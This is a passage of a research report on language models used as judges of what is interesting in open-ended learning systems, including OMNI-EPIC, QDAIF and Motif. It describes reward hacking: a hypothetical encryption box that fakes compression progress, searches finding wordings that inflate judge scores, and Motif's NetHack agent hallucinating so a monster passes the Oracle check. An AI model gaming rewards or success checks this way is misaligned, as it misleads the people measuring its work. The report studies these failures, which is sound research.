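A more capable learner could manufacture its own progress. In October 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he described both science and art as discovering how to compress more. He also proposed compression progress as the best goal to give an AI. In the discussion afterwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a system would do better on this goal by building devices that encrypt very regular data and later reveal the keys. He included the objection in his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a shorter version of which was published as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

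Suppose the AI builds a box that picks a random key of 128 bits, uses it to encrypt a million zeros, and displays the result. Without the key, the million bits look random and the AI has to store them all. The box then displays the key. The AI can now replace the million bits with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros using that key. If the encryption program takes 5,000 bits and the instruction 100, the compression progress is

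$$1{,}000{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 100 = 994{,}900 \text{ bits}.$$

In the next round the box picks a new key. The AI already has the encryption program, so its reward is 999,900 bits. If the box encrypts ten million zeros instead, the reward is about ten times as large, even though the key is the same length. Each round counts as compression progress under the formula, but the AI has learned only another random key.

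Schmidhuber doesn't appear to have published a direct reply, but his theory suggests some partial replies. His learner's record includes its own actions, so a key it chose itself would already be stored, and revealing it would save nothing. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because an external device chooses the key and keeps it hidden.

The time-bounded theory offers a better defence. $K^r(x)$ limits how long a program may run, not how long it takes someone to find it. A short program that contains the right key and encrypts a million zeros exists from the start and runs quickly. The theoretical curve for the encrypted stream therefore drops almost at once to about 5,200 bits, and revealing the key brings no later breakthrough, so the box counts as boring by this standard.

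But a real learner can't follow that curve. Without the key, it might have to try up to $2^{128}$ keys to find the program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the theoretical limit, and encryption is designed to keep an observer far from it. A learner rewarded for its actual compression would still receive a reward each time the box revealed a key. Since the last reward would always be recent, the learner would also keep watching under the recency rule.

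The learners in mazes and Atari games cannot build such a box, so the objection doesn't count against the results on noise. It matters more for systems like OMNI-EPIC that write their own environments, because a program that encrypts zeros and later prints the key takes only a few lines. A designer could forbid encryption, but the same trick works with any puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to explain once someone supplies the answer. Much of mathematics fits that description, so a rule strict enough to exclude every such box would also exclude discoveries the designer wants.

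## The case that the model judge has failures of its own

A model judge is a measure too, so Goodhart's law should apply to it. Its verdicts may match human taste well on ordinary tasks, but a search keeps whatever scores highest, and some tasks score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. Zhang and colleagues predicted this problem when they introduced OMNI. Their remedy is to keep correcting the judge, which they call open-endedness with human feedback (OEHF).

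The OMNI experiments put little optimization pressure on the judge. In Crafter, GPT-3 sorted a fixed list of tasks, and nothing in the system rewrote a task to get a better verdict. In OMNI-EPIC a model does write new tasks, but in the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the second interest check approved nearly all of them. Their progress score, ANNECS-OMNI, couldn't have revealed errors by the judge, because its interest criterion is also a model's verdict.

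Nobody appears to have published a direct trial of OEHF. The closest methods are two that learn from people which differences matter. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) asks people about behaviours and fits a numerical description of behaviour to their answers. Any distance formula can then turn that description into a measure of diversity. The learned description matched human requirements much better than descriptions learned from data alone. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also learns a diversity measure from people, and uses it to make an image generator's output more varied.

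Either method might fix the archive of spinning robots from the start of this report, since people could indicate that the number of spins doesn't matter. But both methods learn how different two things are, while OEHF requires learning whether something is worth pursuing. A proper trial would run a search against a model judge, ask people about the tasks the search found, retrain the judge on their answers, and check whether the next search produced tasks that people rated higher.

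### Choosing the best of a thousand

A calculation shows how much a search can lose to a judge's mistakes. Suppose each candidate task has a true interest $X$, and the judge gives it the score $S = X + E$, where $E$ is the judge's error. Let $X$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If a search scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is about 4.6 on average. Interest and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score, and the winner's true interest is about 2.3. With a perfect judge, the winner's interest would be about 3.2. The imperfect judge's score is twice the winner's true interest, but the winner is still far more interesting than an average candidate, whose interest is 0.

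For an error with variance $\sigma^2$, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

If the judge's errors are spread twice as widely as true interest, then $\sigma^2 = 4$ and, on average, only a fifth of a task's score reflects true interest. The best of 1,000 candidates now scores about 7.2, but its true interest is about 1.4. A less accurate judge therefore gives its top choice a higher score even though the task it picks is less interesting.

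The result is much worse if the judge makes rare but very large errors. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $e$ is $1/e^2$ for every $e$ above 1. (Every error is then at least 1, but adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their order.) Three quarters of the errors are below 2, but one in 900 is above 30. True interest hardly ever exceeds 4, so the candidate with the largest error nearly always wins.

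| True interest of the winner, on average | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Normal error | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 0.08 | 0.003 |

A longer search still finds better tasks when the errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, searching has almost no benefit and a longer search makes the results slightly worse.

Real judges don't fit either model exactly. A judge that only answers yes or no, as in OMNI, can't place one task far above all the others, which limits the damage from any single mistake. But the calculation assumes that candidates arrive at random. An evolutionary search breeds new candidates from earlier winners, so once it finds a phrase that the judge overrates, it can produce many more tasks containing that phrase instead of depending on one-in-900 accidents.

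### A search for better stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include all four of OMNI's, runs a real search with a language model as the judge. The system evolves short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. It sorts them into a grid, whose cells might run from happy endings to tragic ones, and keeps the best text found so far in each cell. In each round, a language model writes a new text in the style of earlier ones. Another model places it in a cell and answers a yes-or-no question about its quality, and the system turns the probability of "yes" into a score. The new text replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher.

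After 2,000 rounds, Bradley and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings. Six people, all authors or their colleagues, rated texts on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, which gave 280 ratings. The judge's scores generally rose with the human ratings, but this relationship did not hold for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found wordings that raised the score without improving the text.

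That may be right, but the breakdown alone is weak evidence. Score differences of less than 0.005 would probably be a poor guide to quality even if nothing had exploited the judge. A comparison of two ways of starting the search is more convincing. The final texts had an average human rating of 3.90 when the search started from examples written by people, but only 2.23 when it started from texts written by a model. The judge scored the two sets about equally, missing the difference that readers saw.

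The human ratings also give little sign that searching harder for quality helped. A method that repeatedly sampled texts from a fixed prompt averaged 4.13, while one that kept building on the highest-scoring texts averaged 3.53. These averages come from about 15 texts per method, so the order could easily change in a larger study. The full system, which also sought variety, averaged 3.90 and covered more kinds of text.

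A cruder judge did worse. Bradley and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that measured how close a text's embedding was to a description of the topic. In the search for opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the winning texts almost repeated the description. When the search started from human-written texts, readers rated this version's results 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the language-model version. A language model is therefore harder to exploit than a simple similarity measure, though its highest scores can still be wrong.

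Bradley and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. They propose training the judge on human feedback so that it recognises texts written to exploit it, or averaging several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In the calculation above, averaging four judges with independent normal errors would raise the true interest of the top-rated candidate out of 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. Averaging would not help if all four shared the same errors, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share some.

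### Rewards from Llama 2 in NetHack

A reinforcement learner may test a judge harder than these searches do, because it can spend hundreds of millions of steps finding out what earns reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built such a learner for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. Their language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, only compares pairs of the short messages, such as "The door opens.", that NetHack displays on about 10% to 20% of screens.

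Klissarov and colleagues collected the messages from games played by another learner at different stages of training. For each pair of messages, Llama 2 first summarised its knowledge of NetHack, then chose the better message or gave no preference. The standard prompt included a few hints about good play, such as killing monsters and going down the dungeon, but no instruction to pick the more interesting message. They found that the choices still favoured events that tend to lead to new discoveries, such as opening a door, since a person can guess that there may be something new behind it.

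A small network then learned to give each message a number $r_\phi$ that reproduced these choices. Under the model they used, the probability that Llama 2 picks message $a$ over message $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}}.$$

If the numbers differ by 1, the higher message should win about 73% of the time. If they differ by 3, it should win about 95% of the time. The learner's intrinsic reward for a message $m$ is then

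$$r_{int}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^\beta & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game and $\beta$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes small rewards, which are more likely to reflect Llama 2's mistakes. Both adjustments protect against exploitation. Without the count, a learner could open and close the same door all day.

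A learner trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score, and combining the two rewards worked better still. The learner trained on the score rushed down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while the one trained on Llama 2's choices killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. In two tasks that rewarded the learner only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made progress, while the game's reward alone and random network distillation both had a success rate of zero. In the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster, but random network distillation did better in the end.

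The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers combined its reward with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle. But when they watched the games, they saw that the learner almost never left the first level.

The learner had found a shortcut. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. Monsters look like other characters to a hallucinating player. The learner then looked for another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the learner survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success marked the task complete.

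Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to reasonable behaviour produce unwanted behaviour when combined. A learner trained only on the Oracle reward didn't find the trick, probably because it never became good enough at staying alive. The learner trained on both rewards learned to survive from Llama 2's choices, which let it exploit a flaw in the success check.

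The most striking failure in this experiment came from a flaw in the rule for detecting the Oracle, not from the learner exploiting something the judge overrates. Llama 2 didn't judge hallucinating to be good play, and the researchers don't report that the learner behaved badly when it followed Llama 2's reward alone. When they changed the rule so that hallucinations no longer counted, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate. OMNI-EPIC's domino task, which the robot could pass by toppling a single domino, has a similar flaw. A good judge of interest could make such flaws easier to find, because it produces more capable learners.

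The judge was unexpectedly sensitive to the wording of its prompt. When Klissarov and colleagues rephrased the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the learner trained with the new prompt walked down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The two prompts produced no significant difference in the game-score task. Someone reading the prompts could hardly have predicted which one would lead the learner to eat yellow molds. Testing the judge on a few examples might not have revealed the difference either, because it appeared only after long training.

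Larger versions of Llama 2 gave higher success rates in the third-level task, which suggests that better judges will reduce some errors. Changing the prompt could also steer the learner. A prompt asking for gold produced 106% more gold than a prompt with no advice about the game, and one asking for combat produced 150% more kills. A prompt asking for descent down the dungeon produced only 17% more descents. With that prompt, one of the messages the judge rewarded most was "The door resists!", which has little to do with descending.

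### Repeats the judge can't see

Even when no search is exploiting its weaknesses, a judge can rate text as novel when it isn't. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) gave language models an opening sentence, such as one about a town with two clocks, and made them continue it for 4,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Without intervention, the models soon repeated themselves. He discouraged literal repeats and inserted a new opening every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," to change the subject. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, rated short sections of the text from 0 to 10 for surprise, coherence, and how well they connected distant ideas.

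The judge made two mistakes that inflated the first version of the results. It gave the writing model credit for sentences that Ono Filho had inserted, and it rated copied text as surprising and, especially, as making good connections between ideas. The copying occurred because Ono Filho used the same four openings in rotation, and the model often responded by repeating what it had written after the same opening earlier. When he inserted an opening every 150 to 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the sections that followed were mostly verbatim copies. The judge could see only the previous 600 tokens, so it often could not recognise a copy.

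Ono Filho corrected for these errors by judging only newly generated text and estimating the effect without the copies. Changing the subject still raised ratings for surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points and ratings for connection by 0.7 to 0.9. But when the judge read whole documents, it found a series of new beginnings and no developing story, a problem that a judge reading one section at a time would miss.

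OMNI-EPIC has some protection against copies, because its judge sees the ten most similar tasks in the archive, however old, and these should include the original of any exact copy. But the judge cannot tell from any ten tasks that the archive as a whole is making no progress. In the corridor of coded machines, each machine differs from its ten nearest neighbours, and the pointlessness is obvious only from the whole row.

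Ono Filho also tried packing items into as few bins as possible, a problem whose answers a program can check. Changing the subject led the writing model to produce three to four times as many valid and distinct methods, but the best one was no better.

### When the generator runs out of variety

A system can also fail because the model that proposes ideas keeps proposing the same ones. A perfect judge wouldn't prevent this, since it can only choose from what it receives.

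*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language models talking to each other with no topic, roles or goal. In the main experiment, three copies of a model exchanged messages for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The full study covered ten models in 73 conditions, with runs of 200 to 1,000 rounds.

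They divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding $e_t$. The distance from the start of the conversation is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1),$$

which is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Over the last 500 rounds the average distance was only 0.192. The models kept using new words, but their meanings stopped moving away from where they began. Separate conversations also stayed close to each other.

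A conversation with a low distance from its start could still range widely around that point, so Kong and colleagues also measured the spread of meanings within each block. This spread fell slightly over time, by 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The models' conversations differed more clearly from people's. In Reddit discussions matched for topic and length, the distance from the start was 0.140 higher than in the models' conversations, and the spread was 0.313 higher.

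The researchers tried 13 remedies, and none reliably restored variety. Some changed only the settings or instructions, such as the randomness of word choice, the length of messages, the personalities in the prompt, and what the models could remember. Others mixed models from different companies, used versions with weaker safety training, reduced the models' tendency to agree with each other, enlarged the group to as many as ten, or inserted unrelated material every 30 rounds. Most conditions had only three conversations, and the correction for multiple comparisons was strict, so the study could have missed moderate benefits, but it probably would have detected a large one.

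Two of the remedies failed in ways that resemble the failures of novelty seeking. When the researchers raised the randomness of word choice from its minimum to its maximum, the vocabulary of a model called Phi-4 grew 36-fold, but the distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the conversation became a kind of noisy television. They also trained a model with a reward for diverse output, and this was the only remedy that made separate conversations significantly more different from each other. In the transcripts, however, each conversation had broken down into repetitive nonsense, different each time. The training had increased measured diversity without producing diverse ideas, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

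No model in this study judged what was interesting, so the results apply only to generators. They also come from systems that receive almost no outside input. OMNI-EPIC receives more, because each new proposal takes account of what a robot has learned. Even in its long run without training, and so without feedback from a robot, its tasks moved well away from the three it started with. An archive and a request for something new may be enough to delay the problem, though 200 tasks is not a long test.

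In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) observed that an agent that set its own tasks repeated itself. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could read and write files, run code and keep notes between sessions. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the data that such models learn from.

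Some of the repetition occurred because the agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task in the next session. It produced the most varied tasks when told to store each task with its actions and outcome, which in effect gave it a better archive. The researchers could also steer it by asking for more novel tasks, but the agent didn't save their advice, so the effect soon disappeared. OEHF would have the same problem if corrections to the judge were only given in a prompt and not stored. Nachkov and colleagues describe these behaviours but don't count them, and a model with 4 billion parameters may not be representative of larger ones.

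A judge can also reduce variety by itself. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, random mutation supplied the images, so the near-identical foxes and fishbones came from Gemini's choices. In OMNI-EPIC, language models both generate and judge, so the generator's effect is harder to separate from the judge's.

### Checking the judge against results

A more direct way to limit a judge's errors is to test its favourites and learn from the results. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific design problems. A language model proposes candidates, such as molecules or changes to a computer program. A separate statistical model predicts how well each candidate will perform and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses both numbers to choose which candidates to put through an expensive test, then adds the results to the statistical model's data.

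The uncertainty estimate keeps the system from treating a guess as a fact. A candidate with a high but uncertain prediction may be excellent, or the statistical model may be overrating it. Testing the candidate shows which is true and makes the model less likely to overrate similar ones. With a fixed judge like Motif's, the agent could exploit the same mistake throughout training.

Yu and colleagues compared their system with a language model that proposed candidates and reflected on its own progress. When searching for better ways to train a small neural network, their system reduced the error measure 2.4 times as much from the same starting point. In antibody design, the average binding energy of its designs was 18.2% lower after 200 tests, where lower is better. In a search for molecules that met several requirements at once, it improved a combined measure of performance by 62.4% compared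 with the language model alone, and by 63.1% compared with a traditional statistical search that used no language model. The language model's proposals were therefore as valuable as the better way of choosing between them.

These results support the claim that a language model's own judgment is a poor guide to which ideas will work. They don't completely isolate the effect of the judge, because the predictions also influenced which candidates the language model proposed next. Every problem also had a measurable result, such as how strongly an antibody binds, whereas the only comparable measure of how interesting an idea is comes from people's reactions.

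Using those reactions as the test results would turn this design into a form of OEHF. People would rate the tasks that the judge scored highest or with the least certainty, and the system would update its predictions before searching further. For robots this needn't add much work, since the people who watched videos of OMNI-EPIC's robot to check its success could also have rated how interesting each task was.

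## Whether models find interesting what people find interesting

OMNI assumes that language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Zhang and colleagues checked this only against their own list of interesting tasks. Later studies have compared models with people more directly, using mathematics, short stories and research ideas. None of them covers the simple game and robot tasks that OMNI's judge sorted, so they test the general assumption but not that judge.

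### Ratings of contest problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowdworkers with some college mathematics to rate problems from American high-school contests. Each person thought about a problem for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The set contained eight contest problems, a reworked version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?". Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems, 20 times each.

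The researchers averaged each model's ratings for each problem and compared them with the human averages. They measured agreement with $R^2$, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of averages that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When they randomly split the people into two groups and compared the groups, $R^2$ was 0.72 (95% interval 0.53–0.87).

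A model that scores 0.78 doesn't predict people better than people do, because the models were compared with the whole group's averages, which are less noisy than those of each half. After the standard correction for this, a perfect model could be expected to score at most about 0.92. The best models still come fairly close. But 18 problems is a small sample, and if the controls are included in the result, a sum that everybody finds dull would raise the scores.

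Averages also hide how much people disagree. To compare the full spread of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. Two random halves of the people were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the people, and the other eleven models were 15.6 to 21.9 points away. Mistral 7B came this close only when it was set to choose its words more randomly. At a less random setting its distance was 19.0, so its wider spread probably came from chance rather than a range of tastes. A pool of four models was only 9.1 points from the people, but a pool can reproduce the spread of human opinion without showing who would like which problem.

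People also distinguish interest from difficulty more than most models do. The $R^2$ between the two averaged 0.47 within one person's ratings, but was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Noise may explain part of this gap, because the human figure comes from individuals, while the model figures seem to come from averages over many answers. If the gap is real, a judge that mostly rates difficulty would add little to a system like OMNI, which already controls difficulty through learning progress.

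In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. For every reason, their answers ranged from unimportant to very important. Most models, when asked each question 50 times, gave only one or two different answers to it.

### The theorems mathematicians single out

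People may say one thing interests them but choose another, so Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, looked at choices mathematicians had already made, which economists call revealed preferences. The main source was Mathlib, a library of mathematics for Lean, a program that checks proofs. It contains 237,115 theorems written by people, most of them minor steps towards something else. Gangloff used three signs that mathematicians had singled out a theorem: contributors had marked it as a main result of its file, curators had put it on one of four lists of important mathematics, or it had a name in the documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem.

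Gangloff then tried to predict these choices from 15 features that a program can calculate as soon as a theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and the number of subfields the proof draws on. If $\varphi_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ for theorem $x$, and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that group $c$ gives to that feature, the theorem's interest to that group is

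$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x).$$

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the chosen theorems from the rest. For comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, a language model released in 2024, rated each theorem from 0 ("a routine technical lemma") to 9 ("a famous landmark theorem") without seeing its name.

The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out higher than a theorem from the same subfield that they didn't single out. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

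| | Marked as main result | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| All 15 features (24,000 theorems) | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Judge, statement and proof (same 24,000) | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |

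The regression on the features did better than the judge when the judge was given only the statement, but many of the features describe the proof. When the judge was given the proof too, the two did about equally well on marked and named theorems, and the judge did better on lists. This is a good result for the judge, because the regression was trained on thousands of examples of mathematicians' choices and the judge had no such training for the task. Combining the two worked best, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

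Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. Remembering famous statements wouldn't fully explain the pattern, because the lead was about the same on an undergraduate curriculum as on lists of landmark theorems, and the judge slightly trailed the features on named theorems. However, the prompt asked how significant or central mathematicians would consider a result, and the top of the scale was a famous theorem, so the scores could reflect a theorem's standing as well as its interest.

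Some of the features resemble the intrinsic rewards described earlier. One is a form of prediction error: how badly a language model predicts the wording of the statement. Ranking theorems by this error put the unlisted theorem above the listed one in about 70% of pairs, perhaps because the model had read versions of the well-known theorems. For marked theorems, this ranking was no better than guessing.

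Gangloff also measured how much later proofs used each theorem, including how much shorter the library becomes when the theorem is stated once instead of having its proof repeated. Rewarding a discovery for how much it shortens the rest of a learner's record is a similar idea. Adding these measures of later use to the 15 features improved the AUROC by at most 0.003. Such shortening may still be a good reward for a learner, but it doesn't explain which theorems mathematicians single out.

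### Shared and personal interest

Gangloff splits each group's weights into a shared part $w_0$, which is the same for every group, and a deviation that belongs to that group. The share of a group's predictable choices that the shared part accounts for is

$$s_c = \frac{\text{AUROC}_c(w_0) - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_c(w_c) - 0.5}.$$

For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783, so the shared weights achieve $0.258/0.283 = 91\%$ of the own weights' gain over 0.5. The share is 99% for lists and 98% for names. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that have a short statement but a long proof, rest on a deep chain of earlier results, involve several subfields, and have a statement unlike earlier ones.

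These percentages describe only the part of a group's choices that the features can predict, so they don't mean that mathematicians agree on 91% to 99% of what is interesting. Even a group's own weights put 22% of the pairs for marked theorems in the wrong order. The groups also chose mostly different theorems. Of the theorems that at least one of two groups singled out, both singled out only 3% to 10%, although this is partly because a list of landmarks and a summary of a file have different purposes.

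The shared weights also come from a model trained on all three groups' choices. Weights fitted only to the named theorems score 0.706 on the marked ones, which is 73% of the predictable signal by the same formula. A system that learned what some mathematicians find interesting might therefore lose more than 9% of the signal when used by others.

Weights fitted separately to each subfield of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, predicted that subfield's choices no better than weights fitted to all subfields together. Individual mathematicians did differ. Gangloff took 500 prolific arXiv authors and treated the results stated in a paper's introduction as its author's choices. For each author, Gangloff fitted a personal deviation to each half of the papers separately. The two deviations correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.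 Personal taste is therefore real and fairly stable, but including it raised the AUROC on an author's other papers by only 0.008.

### Other libraries and later choices

Gangloff tested whether the shared weights reflect more than the habits of Mathlib's contributors by applying them to two libraries built by other communities on different logical systems. Only five features were available in all three libraries. In Metamath's main library, Mathlib's weights predicted which theorems belong to a well-known list of 100 theorems with an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to that library. In the library of HOL Light, another proof checker, they predicted which theorems are named after a person better than the library's own weights did, with an AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.715.

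The first of these results is not fully independent, because the same list of 100 theorems is one of the four that Gangloff used in Mathlib. It shows that the weights recognise much the same theorems in a different notation. Mathlib's weights also failed on Metamath theorems with other kinds of names. These are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the weights ranked them below ordinary theorems.

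Ordinary research papers were harder for both methods. Gangloff collected 384,000 results from 20,144 papers and tried to predict which ones were stated in the papers' introductions, comparing results only within the same paper. The judge scored 0.669, features of the proof scored 0.626, and features of the statement scored 0.529, barely above chance. Informal proofs leave out many of the steps they rely on, so the features that work best in Mathlib are incomplete or missing.

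Predicting later choices gave mixed results. Gangloff took Mathlib's lists from four past dates and predicted which theorems curators would add afterwards. The features scored 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions, such as Roth's theorem, were famous long before anyone added them to Mathlib. A harder test was to predict which of a paper's results later authors would cite by number. The features scored 0.569 and the judge 0.591. Whether the original author had stated the result in the introduction, and whether it was a theorem or a lemma, predicted these citations better than either (0.625).

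Gangloff acknowledges that mathematicians may single out a result for reasons other than finding it interesting. A famous author attracts citations, some results are in a curriculum because they are easy to teach, and many papers cite a technical lemma because their proofs need it. These influences affect different groups, so they are less likely to explain a pattern found in all three groups. A more general limitation is that the people who maintain libraries and lists may be more conservative than other mathematicians. The data also leave out scientists who value mathematics for its applications.

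### Surprise in short stories

The evidence is much less favourable for fiction. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by Reddit users and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) rated the same stories, and neither the volunteers nor the model knew who had written them.

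The researchers compared the ratings of the human-written stories using Kendall's τ, which is the share of story pairs that the two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. For surprise, τ was 0.01, so the model's ratings gave no indication of which stories people found surprising. It was 0.23 for creativity and highest, at 0.31, for the amount of detail.

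Some of this disagreement may come from the method. Each story had only about two human ratings, and Tutone and colleagues don't give a figure for how well the readers agreed with each other. The model's surprise ratings averaged 4.77 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish between stories. The study therefore doesn't show that no model can recognise a surprising story, especially since it tested only one model as a judge.

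A second result is harder to attribute to noise, because it compares averages over 100 stories. People rated the human-written and model-written stories about equally for novelty, at 3.03 and 3.18 respectively. The model rated them 4.20 and 4.90. It also gave every model-written story the maximum score for creativity and originality. A system that generated stories and used this model to pick the most creative would have no basis for choosing between them.

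Asking a model whether a story is surprising is also different from measuring how well the model predicts it. Tutone and colleagues measured how hard the stories' wording was for Llama 3.3 to predict, and the same model rated the less predictable stories slightly less surprising.

### Ratings of research ideas

The largest study of interest itself, rather than novelty or creativity, is *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024). Gu and Krenn used GPT-4 to propose over 4,400 research collaborations, each combining a scientist's work with a colleague's, and 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society in Germany rated the ideas. Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, even if the scientist would never pursue it, which is much the same way an exploring system uses an interest check.

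Scientists gave the ideas an average rating of 2.40 out of 5. The most common rating was 1, but 24.9% of the ideas received a 4 or 5. Some of the prompts contained pairs of concepts that a separate program predicted would attract many citations. Scientists found the ideas from these prompts, if anything, slightly less interesting than those from random pairs, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance. This is a reason for caution about SciDER's benchmark, which uses the impact of papers to measure the novelty of ideas.

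Gu and Krenn also tested whether a program could predict the ratings. According to Gangloff, GPT-4o predicted them with an AUROC of about 0.67 without any training on them. A small network trained on the ratings scored 0.64 but was more precise at the top of its ranking, which matters most for a system that keeps only its best ideas.

Other studies of research ideas are mostly about novelty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* compares models' ratings with 25,139 expert ratings. A model that searched the literature came closest to the experts, but its ratings correlated with theirs at no more than 0.35 on any quality. Model ratings also clustered just above the middle of the scale, so they were of little use for predicting which of two ideas a scientist would prefer.

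*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes the same tendency when models rate novelty on a five-point scale. The models mostly chose 3 or 4 and avoided calling anything "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, still avoid extreme scores when rating the same 1,381 ideas. The models' explanations for their scores closely resemble those of experts, so a convincing explanation is not good evidence that the score is right.

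A model's low agreement with experts matters less if experts also disagree with each other. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier system for reviewing papers, where the correlation was 0.41 between two human reviewers and 0.42 between the model and a human. It also notes that its own test on 98 ideas slightly favours the model, because the test compares the model with the average of several people but compares people only with each other.

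### Average taste and individual taste

The number of people behind each human score explains part of the difference between these results. Suppose the ratings of any two people correlate at $r_1$, and that each person's departures from the common view are independent. The averages of two separate groups of $n$ people then correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}.$$

In the study of contest problems, most problems had about 32 raters, so each half had about 16. An $R^2$ of 0.72 between the halves is a correlation of 0.85, which implies that $r_1$ is about 0.26. A model that predicted the common view perfectly would correlate with the average of $n$ people at $\sqrt{r_n}$, which is 0.96 for 32 people, 0.64 for two and 0.51 for one. The best model had an $R^2$ of 0.78 with the whole group, but its $R^2$ with a single participant would be about 0.22.

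The gap between contest problems and research ideas is therefore smaller than it looks. A correlation of 0.35 is far below 0.88 (an $R^2$ of 0.78), but a scientist's rating of an idea may be as noisy as a crowdworker's rating of a problem. If ratings are normally distributed, a τ of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, so models may judge the creativity of stories about as well as they judge ideas. Noise alone is less likely to explain the τ of 0.01 for surprise or the preference for stories written by models.

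A judge that reflects only the common view is also of limited use when an idea's value depends on the enthusiasm of a few people. If nine scientists rate an idea 1 and a tenth rates it 5, the average is 1.4, and the judge would discard the idea.

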